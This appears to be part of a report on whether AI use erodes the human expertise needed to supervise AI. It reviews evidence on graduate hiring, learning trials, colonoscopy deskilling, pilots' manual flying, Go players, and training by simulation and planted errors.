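By early 2026 the unemployment rate of recent American graduates had reached 5.6 percent, up 1.6 points in three years. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a research group in Washington, argues that AI is probably not responsible. It reports that 85 percent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown since 2023. If AI were the cause, unemployment should also have risen more among young graduates than among young people without degrees, who are much less exposed to AI, but it rose by similar amounts in both groups. The institute puts much of the blame on a low hiring rate across the economy.

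The 85 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it covers four very broad groups of occupations and counts workers of all ages. Employment in a group can grow even as the number of beginners in it falls. The fastest-growing group was services, which employs about one young graduate in eight, so a law graduate who waits tables counts as working in a growing occupation group. The comparison of unemployment rates is stronger evidence, but it could also mislead if graduates who can't find professional work take jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had.

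Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when the new graduates entered the job market. The rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had not started looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

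These findings are consistent with the payroll records. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but now works in a shop is employed, but one fewer programmer is in training. The supply of supervisors depends more on the number of people in each occupation than on the unemployment rate.

The more recent payroll figures show no recovery. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update from ADP's research arm, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline. Their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, updated on 21 October, reports that the declines among the youngest workers are deepening, with faint signs of the same pattern up to age 34.

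The spread to older ages may mean that employers have begun to do without people who have several years' experience, or only that the small groups of beginners hired since 2023 are getting older, as in the example of the hiring freeze. If the second explanation is right, the shortage will move up through each profession and in the 2030s will reach the age at which people take charge of difficult work, even if hiring recovers before then.

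### Where the missing beginners went

Nobody has followed the people who would have taken these jobs, and they are hard to find in ordinary statistics. Atkinson and Yamco point out that the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who never finds work as a programmer might appear as an unemployed waiter. Some beginners may also have joined new companies, which a fixed sample of ADP clients leaves out.

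*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, comes closer by tracking graduates by field of study. Among graduates in the most exposed fields, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. However, the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no sign of young graduates moving to occupations outside their field. Both findings can be true, since an accounting graduate who joins a small charity instead of a large audit firm earns less but is still an accountant. Whether she becomes a good auditor may depend on who trains her, which is the problem Ide's model describes.

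Headcounts also don't show what beginners would have learned in the missing jobs. The payroll study puts customer service representatives and software developers in the same exposure group. A few years of fixing other people's code probably does a lot to prepare someone to supervise an AI system, but answering routine complaints may do little. If most of the missing jobs were routine work like this, society has lost wages and opportunities but few future supervisors. To tell, an economist would need to know which tasks the beginners used to do and how many of them went on to senior work.

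The losses so far may also be small enough to make up. Suppose a profession used to take on 100 beginners a year, of whom 50 stayed and became experts. If it now takes on 80, it can still produce 50 experts by keeping more of them, perhaps through better pay or more careful selection. If it takes on only 40, it can't produce 50 even if everyone stays. The declines in the payroll records are closer to the drop to 80, although demand for people who can check AI's work may also be rising.

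That calculation assumes that a beginner hired today learns as much as one hired in 2019. Payroll records don't show whether a junior developer writes and debugs her own programs or passes along an AI agent's code.

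## What happens to people's skills when AI does the work

Researchers can measure what people learn or forget when AI does the work by testing them without it. Most of the people tested so far were learners, often tested only minutes after the AI had helped them. There is less evidence about experienced workers who use AI, though older kinds of automation have been studied for longer. Most of these studies measured whether people could do a task, and few tested whether they could find the mistakes in someone else's attempt.

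### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. A random half could use an AI assistant that would write both programs correctly on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which covered finding faults in code, working out what code did and understanding the ideas behind Trio, but not writing code. Shen and Tamkin consider these skills important for overseeing code written by AI, so this is one of the few experiments on learning to check.

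Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary from Tamkin's employer, reports average scores of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 77 percent of the engineers without AI did better than the average engineer who had it. The gap was widest on finding faults. The engineers without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think made them better at finding faults. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

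Scores varied greatly with how people used the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the engineers into six groups:

| How they used the AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
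| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The twelve engineers in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The twelve in the last three averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the engineers who had no AI. AI may do little harm to people who use it to understand their work, but the groups are tiny and the engineers chose how to use it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the random assignment shows that AI lowered the average score, while the difference between the groups is only descriptive. An engineer who likes to know how things work may ask the AI more questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway.

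InfoQ (2026) reports the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the trial measured how people learn something new, not how AI affects programmers in general. That seems right. More than half of the engineers had been coding for at least seven years, and nothing in the trial suggests that an hour with AI made them worse at what they already knew. The engineers also took the quiz within minutes of finishing the programs, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted. However, Anthropic expects coding agents to affect learning more than the trial's assistant did, which only answered questions in a chat window.

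Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep participants from using AI. In their first pilot, 35 percent of those told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to recruit from a different platform and check screen recordings. An employer testing what its staff can do without AI would have to monitor them just as closely.

### A tutor that withholds answers

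In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two kinds of AI help at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others had a chat assistant much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor that ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was told to give hints without giving away the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

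During practice, pupils with only books scored an average of 28 out of 100. Those with the chat assistant scored about 14 points higher, and those with the tutor 36 points higher. On the exam, pupils who had practised with only books averaged 32. Those who had used the chat assistant scored about 5 points, or 17 percent, lower, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the books-only group. Withholding answers therefore seems to have prevented the harm, but the tutor more than doubled practice scores without improving exam results.

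Pupils with the chat assistant didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. A law firm therefore couldn't rely on either its trainees' opinions of their own skills or their AI-assisted drafts to tell which of them could supervise AI.

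The exam tested whether pupils could solve problems immediately after practising. But the practice scores also give some evidence about whether pupils checked GPT-4's answers, because it made many mistakes. When Bastani and colleagues typed the pupils' most common request, "What is the answer?", GPT-4 answered correctly only 51 percent of the time. Their estimates imply that the chat assistant raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems GPT-4 always got right. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, pupils who had it scored about 9 points lower than pupils with only books, so many of them evidently accepted wrong answers.

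The assistant's wrong answers do not seem to explain the poor exam results, though. Pupils who used it did not clearly fall further behind on an exam question when it had reasoned wrongly on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the assistant as a "crutch". They learned less because it did the work for them, which is a form of never-skilling. The mis-skilling that Abdulnour and colleagues describe probably played little part.

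### Why trials of learners disagree

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) brings together other randomised trials, whose results are mixed. In trials with 1,222 participants, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered people's later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about a third of the way up from the bottom. Fan and colleagues gave ChatGPT to some of 117 people writing essays. Those people wrote better essays but learned neither more nor less than the others. Contractor and Reyes studied 211 participants and found that an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining a week later.

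What people asked the AI for may explain much of the difference. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But these people, like the engineers learning Trio, had chosen how to use the AI. Of these trials, only the one by Bastani and colleagues assigned different kinds of AI help at random, so it is the best evidence that the tool's design matters. Its tutor, though, differed from the chat assistant in accuracy as well as in withholding answers.

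All these trials tested people within days at most, so they can't show what someone will be able to do after years of working with AI. Small daily losses might add up to a large one. Or an engineer who at first learned little about Trio might catch up later, when the AI gets stuck and she has to read the manual.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. People remained confident that their AI-assisted answers were right, but their confidence that they could prove it declined on the harder problems. The survey mostly measured how people felt about their ability to check answers, rather than the ability itself. Only 21 to 36 people took part each time, and there was no comparison group, so the survey can't show that AI was responsible.

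### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspected growths on the screen, and the clinics used it on some days but not others.

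In the three months before the doctors began using AI, they found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The comparison covers 795 unaided examinations before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues measured how well the doctors did the work, which here is close to measuring how well they could check the AI, because a doctor who can find an adenoma without help can also notice one that the AI has failed to mark.

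Several things besides the AI changed that winter. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the decline almost unchanged. However, Budzyń and colleagues did not know the reason for more than a third of the patients' examinations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

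The clinics also became much busier, doing 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors were hurrying. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. That could be regression to the mean, since unusually good months are often followed by more ordinary ones.

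The results from the days with AI suggest that something besides lost skill also lowered the detection rate. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI, although this difference could be due to chance. A review of earlier trials had found that AI adds about 8 percentage points. Busier clinics or a change in patients would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. If using AI weakens doctors' unaided performance, those trials compared AI with doctors who were already doing worse than usual.

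Even if the AI did cause the decline, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and they were still doing more than half as many unaided examinations as before. When discussing trends unrelated to AI, Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would probably not change much in so short a time. They suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used AI during colonoscopy, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

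A habit of looking less carefully would be closer to automation bias than to deskilling, except that it continues on days when there is no AI to rely on. A doctor with this habit may only need to see her own results, rather than retrain.

The decline may also have been less harmful than it looks from the headline figure. The doctors found about 6 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 examinations both before and after the AI arrived. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but the decline was apparently in the less dangerous growths.

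### Later colonoscopy studies

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI, 26.7 percent while they used it and 27.2 percent afterwards. These differences could easily be due to chance.

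The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was no better than the first. The AI had helped them find more growths without teaching them to do so alone, much as GPT-4 helped the Turkish pupils with their practice problems. But their unaided detection didn't get worse. They had all done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so the trial doesn't show what would happen to a doctor who had AI from the first day.

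Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it by the final phase. If the effect is a habit, it may fade once doctors stop using AI, but few are likely to stop. A supervisor who uses AI most days and has to manage without it when it fails is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

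The two results may not conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial also counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. A decline limited to small growths would fit both studies. The Norwegian figures also don't rule out a moderate loss among the experienced doctors, from 28 to about 23 percent.

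Other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of AI use, and the best doctors improved faster than before. An editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal", but Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it. That study compared only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the result.

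*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. News reports have sometimes been more confident. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the study as showing how quickly AI can erode human abilities. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect. Even so, in a survey of American health-care workers, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

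### What pilots and accountants lost

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In 2014, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble when all the automation was off and they had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work". Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

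Casner and colleagues tested pilots' flying only once and had no earlier scores for them, so the weak results might partly reflect skills the pilots never had. But the pattern is consistent with a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited in Gan and Gan, which found that people who stop using their skills lose cognitive ones faster than physical ones.

This matters because supervising AI is almost entirely cognitive. A pilot whose reasoning is rusty can still hold the aircraft level, but a lawyer reviewing a contract has no such physical skill to fall back on. Of the skills Casner and colleagues tested, knowing where the aircraft should be was the closest to checking, and it was among the weakest. Pilots rely on it to notice when the autopilot is taking the aircraft somewhere else.

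Long experience may not protect people either. Gan and Gan describe a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school did. This study also tested people at a single point in time, and pilots who fly more may differ from the rest in other ways. Regulators have nevertheless responded to such evidence by encouraging or requiring recent practice.

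If the same is true of other occupations, a country can't count on its current experts to keep their skills until they retire. Suppose a law firm's partners have thirty years of experience but stopped drafting contracts two years ago, when AI took over. Their credentials haven't changed, but if they are like the pilots, they may now be worse at reviewing contracts than associates at another firm who still draft every week.

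Lenharo also describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had spent more than ten years using a non-AI automated accounting system. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Nobody had needed to notice this while the system did those tasks for them. The study is one of the few to cover a period long enough for deskilling in the strict sense, and it suggests that people can forget how to do even basic parts of their job.

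But the accountants could no longer do the work, which is different from being unable to check it. An accountant who has forgotten how to calculate how much value a delivery van loses each year may still see that the van can't be worth more than when it was new. She would be less likely to notice that the software had spread the cost over eight years when it should have been five. Supervisors who have lost their skills may still catch obvious errors, so employers may not realise that these supervisors are missing the subtle ones.

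### Why Go players improved

Professional players of the board game Go have had superhuman AI for longer than most workers, and they have improved. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, in March 2016, and players could soon study with strong programs of their own. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare each move with the best one available. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also broke from previously played sequences earlier in the game, and their new moves improved the most.

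Shin and colleagues found evidence suggesting that players had learned something about Go that they could apply to new positions, and had not just memorised the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the players' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and even these improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

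Some evidence also suggests that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who could not use the new software, did not improve significantly, while players who could use it did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones. If other professions are similar, beginners may have the most to gain from being taught by AI, but also the most to lose when it does their work.

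Shin and colleagues' results call for some caution, partly because they used a program to judge people who had studied with similar programs. A player who had merely picked up the programs' style would get better marks. But these programs beat the best human players, so someone who plays more like them probably also plays better.

Unlike most workers, Go players have a strong reason to learn, because they have to compete without AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that serious players almost everywhere now use AI to prepare and to review their games, but a player who lets the program do the thinking will lose. A law firm's clients want a good contract and seldom care whether the lawyer could have written it alone. The lawyer therefore has good reason to use AI the way the fastest engineers in the Trio experiment did, though those engineers scored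 39 percent on the quiz.

In Go, too, the improvement over about five years was in doing the work. Shin and colleagues did not test whether the players had become better at spotting a bad move by a program stronger than they are, as its supervisor would have to do.

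## Whether deliberate training can replace everyday practice

Most workers, unlike Go players, have no strong reason of their own to practise without AI, so someone else has to require or arrange it. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long done so, because machines do much of the routine control in both industries and people must take over when something fails. Hospitals and airports have tried other substitutes for everyday experience, including simulators and planted errors.

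### Reactor operators

Operators of American nuclear reactors need a federal licence. To keep it active, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, under the rules on *Licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. Before returning, an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours in the role under a licensed operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant and every shift handover procedure.

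Operators get no practice at emergencies while a reactor is running normally, so time on shift isn't enough. They also complete a training programme that lasts up to two years and then repeats, with a written examination and a yearly operating test. The rules list 27 operations and faults for them to practise, where these apply to the plant's design. They practise twelve of these every year, including starting up the reactor, losing coolant and losing electrical power. They practise the other fifteen, which include stuck control rods and the failure of an automatic control system, every two years. Operators can use a simulator if it behaves like their own plant and has a similar arrangement of controls. A plant can also design its own programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves it.

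This answers much of Bainbridge's complaint about automation. Operators rehearse faults that most of them will never meet, and an examiner regularly checks that they can still handle those faults. But the rules are based on what a cautious regulator considers necessary, not on an experiment comparing operators who worked seven shifts with operators who worked four. Gan and Gan point out that the evidence from nuclear power and aviation doesn't isolate how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors unaided.

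### Airline pilots

The rule for American airline pilots is simpler. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification*, a pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft they are to fly within the past 90 days, and may do them in an approved simulator. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more while a check pilot observes, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure, and the check pilot can ask for extra manoeuvres. The rule sets no minimum amount of hand flying between takeoff and landing.

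RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas, reports that manual flying averaged less than five minutes per flight in data from three large airlines.

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, encouraged but did not require them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights. An analysis had found that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) warned that continuous use of the autopilot could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft got into trouble.

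Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide analysis to support the figure. Only two of the nine randomly chosen airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot.

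Two of the nine airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. Tests didn't make up for the lack of practice either. A pilot who examined other pilots for the FAA said that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

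Asking pilots how much they practise can't replace measuring it. The auditors cite a test of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. As a group, they still scored below the FAA's standard when they had only basic instruments.

The audit also covered monitoring, which is closer to what a supervisor of AI does. An earlier review had found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 American airline accidents, yet only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the auditors they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for the phrases pilots are supposed to call out. When the auditors recommended that the FAA define ways to measure it, the agency agreed to describe a monitoring pilot's duties but declined to base training on metrics. So even in an industry with licences, simulators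 and flight recorders, requiring pilots to monitor the automation was easier than assessing how well they did it.

The FAA has since required airlines to train pilots in more manual manoeuvres, such as recovering from a stall, but it still doesn't set a minimum amount of manual flying. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them. This makes some sense, because a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might make them up in poor conditions. But finding the right number requires measuring how much pilots practise and how well they then fly, and the auditors had found that hardly anyone was measuring how much they practised.

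Europe's regulator also relies on encouragement. According to EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30 percent of the training managers and chief pilots surveyed at just over twenty airlines admitted knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Respondents said that pilots avoided practising because they feared an imprecise approach would show up in the flight data, and that less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. The survey was small, and the training consultancy that ran it has an interest in the subject, but the last point is plausible and worrying, because beginners may be the least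 willing to risk looking clumsy when practice is voluntary.

An employer that wants its lawyers to draft some contracts without AI would face the same difficulties. The drafts would take longer and contain more mistakes, and a junior lawyer who thought her manager was counting her mistakes would go back to the AI. The employer would have to require the practice, keep the results out of pay decisions, and record how much practice was done.

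People may not need much practice to recover a skill they once had. RASG-PA cites a 2011 thesis by Puentes reporting that pilots returning after a break regained up to 75 percent of their proficiency in as little as five minutes. A pilot in an emergency may not have five minutes, but a lawyer whose AI system has broken down could spend a day on refresher exercises. Such exercises would help only people who had already learned the skill.

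### Simulators in medicine and nursing

Beginners have no skill to refresh, so the more important question is whether designed exercises can teach one from the start. Medical researchers have studied this the most, because hospitals have good reasons not to let novices learn on patients.

*Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011) pooled 14 studies with 633 learners, most of them medical students or doctors in specialist training. The learners used simulators for deliberate practice, a demanding method in which they worked repeatedly on a well-defined task at the right level of difficulty, with measurement and feedback. In many of the studies, they continued until they reached a set standard. Ordinary clinical training, by contrast, often follows the old surgical motto "see one, do one, teach one".

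In every study, people trained by simulation scored higher on average than those trained in the ordinary way. The pooled correlation between type of training and final score was 0.71. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations, so the average person trained on a simulator would outscore about 98 percent of those trained in the ordinary way.

The design of the studies may explain part of that gap. Four of the 14 had no ordinarily trained group and compared learners with their own scores before the course, which shows that the training taught them something but not that it worked better than ordinary training. In six studies, the final test took place on a simulator, which would favour people who had practised on one. Other studies are more convincing because they measured how doctors treated real patients. In one, assessors scored surgeons during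 gallbladder operations, and in another, researchers used hospital records to see how well doctors had followed the guidelines for treating cardiac arrest.

Another possible reason is that the simulator groups got more teaching. Walsh (2014), in *Comment on “Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice”*, made this objection to a later trial in spinal anaesthesia, where one group took the standard course and the other took the same course plus practice on a simulator. The extra teaching may not matter to a regulator who wants competent doctors, but it matters to an employer who has to choose between an hour of simulation and an hour of real work.

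Nurse training provides a better test of that choice. *The NCSBN National Simulation Study* (Hayden, Smiley and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned students at ten American nursing programmes to one of three groups. The first group spent nearly all of its clinical hours with patients, while simulation replaced a quarter of those hours for the second group and half for the third. Among the 666 students who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in clinical competence, knowledge or licensing examination pass rates. Their managers also rated the groups about equally after six weeks, three months and six months at work.

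In the formula by Catalini and colleagues, fidelity is how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real practice. If fidelity were only 0.5 for nursing, replacing half of the clinical hours with simulation would reduce effective practice to 75 percent of its original level. If practice counts for somewhat more than theory (γ = 0.4), expertise would then eventually settle about 16 percent lower. Hayden and colleagues found no sign of such a loss, which suggests that an hour of good simulation teaches nurses nearly as much as an hour with patients. However, managers' ratings may be too coarse to detect a moderate difference, and even the group with the most simulation spent half of its clinical hours with real patients.

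More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing*, reviewed 42 studies and combined the results of 21 that compared simulation directly with teaching on patients. Students taught by simulation scored 0.96 standard deviations higher. But there were signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing, and Prothero and colleagues conclude only that simulation "may be as good as" teaching on patients.

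Most of these skills involve carrying out a procedure, such as inserting a tube into a vein. McGaghie and colleagues say their result does not cover judgement under pressure, medical decision-making or situation awareness, which are much of what a supervisor needs. The skill in their review closest to checking is listening to a patient's heart, where the doctor has to recognise a murmur among normal sounds. Two of the studies, with a total of 206 learners, taught this on simulators, and learners got better at it. So designed exercises can teach people to detect a fault, at least when teachers know what the fault sounds like and can play it as often as learners need.

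### Planted errors

Some employers build training exercises into the job. Airport security officers look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. When targets are this rare, people more readily judge a bag to be clean, so they miss more of the bags that aren't. The officers also get almost no feedback, since nobody tells them about a weapon that everyone missed.

Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see more threats and find out whether they caught them. Airports also use the results to measure how well screeners detect threats, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger write in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some of the combined images look artificial.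 A screener might learn to spot the fakes without getting better at finding real bombs.

There is clear evidence that screeners can improve with practice. Regular training on software that adapts its difficulty to each person has greatly increased their detection of guns, knives, explosive devices and other banned items. But they do this training away from the queue, so these gains don't show how much the planted images add.

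Mitchell and colleagues want employers to plant errors in AI agents' work in the same way. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 changes to a company's software, and an engineer reviews 100 changes a week. She will see a real mistake about once every ten weeks. If the company plants a mistake in one of every 100 changes, she will also see a planted one every week. This gives her far more practice and lets the company measure how many of the planted mistakes she catches.

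Six months would be too short to measure one reviewer's detection rate precisely. She would have seen only about 25 planted mistakes, and if she caught 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to 91 percent. The company couldn't tell from that whether she was good or mediocre. It could pool results across a team to judge the team's overall checking, or plant more mistakes and accept that reviewing would take longer.

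Planting errors in software is also riskier than projecting an image of a bomb onto a suitcase, because a security hole that an engineer misses could reach customers unless the company removes it automatically. The company also has to think of the errors to plant. If it uses only the kinds it already knows about, its reviewers may get better at catching those and score well while still missing other kinds.

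### AI as a teacher

AI may make exercises like these much cheaper, and it can also teach directly. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with well-designed classes in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students studied one topic with the tutor at home and another in class, in an order that varied by group. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The advantage was roughly 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in teaching.

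The students took the tests soon after each lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered months later. Other trials found mixed results once the help was removed. Bastani and colleagues' tutor did not improve pupils' unaided exam results, while most of the unaided gain that Contractor and Reyes found lasted a week. A week is long enough to rule out the simplest kind of cramming, but a gain that lasts a week is weak evidence that someone will still notice an accounting error two years into a job.

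Kestin and colleagues also compared the tutor with classes, not with work experience. If AI tutors doubled what an hour of theory teaches, the benefit would depend heavily on γ, the weight of theory relative to practice in the formula by Catalini and colleagues. For a beginner who gets 90 percent less practice than before, better teaching would raise eventual expertise from 50 to 81 percent of the old level if γ is 0.7, but only from 25 to 33 percent if γ is 0.4.

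An AI tutor can help with practice too, by producing cases to work through. For example, it could write fifty versions of a lease, put a different fault in each and then explain what the trainee missed. This would be far more practice than a junior lawyer used to get in a month, with better feedback. It works best where somebody already knows the right answer, as with Bastani and colleagues' tutor, for which teachers supplied the solutions. An AI system that doesn't recognise a kind of error can't be relied on to teach people to find it.

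### Teaching people to supervise AI

Doctors already use AI with little teaching on how to check it. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of doctors in postgraduate training were using AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, but 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction in it. More than a third of those most familiar with the tools had little confidence in using them, so using AI had not been enough to make these doctors feel able to judge it.

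Medical schools have begun to respond. Dartmouth's has announced an AI curriculum that runs through all four years of training, and the Association of American Medical Colleges has published principles and a policy checklist. Tsim and colleagues argue that policies for whole classes don't help much at the moment when a student decides whether to open an AI tool. They propose teaching students to sort each task into one of four categories:

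| Category | When it applies | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | The learner lacks the knowledge to do the task or check the result | AI does the task |
| Complement | The task needs both expertise and AI | An experienced person uses AI to do more than either could alone |
| Aid | The learner can make a judgement with support | The learner does the thinking and uses AI for help |
| Non-negotiable | AI can't supply the judgement, or leaving it to AI would cost the learner too much | The learner works with a human expert |

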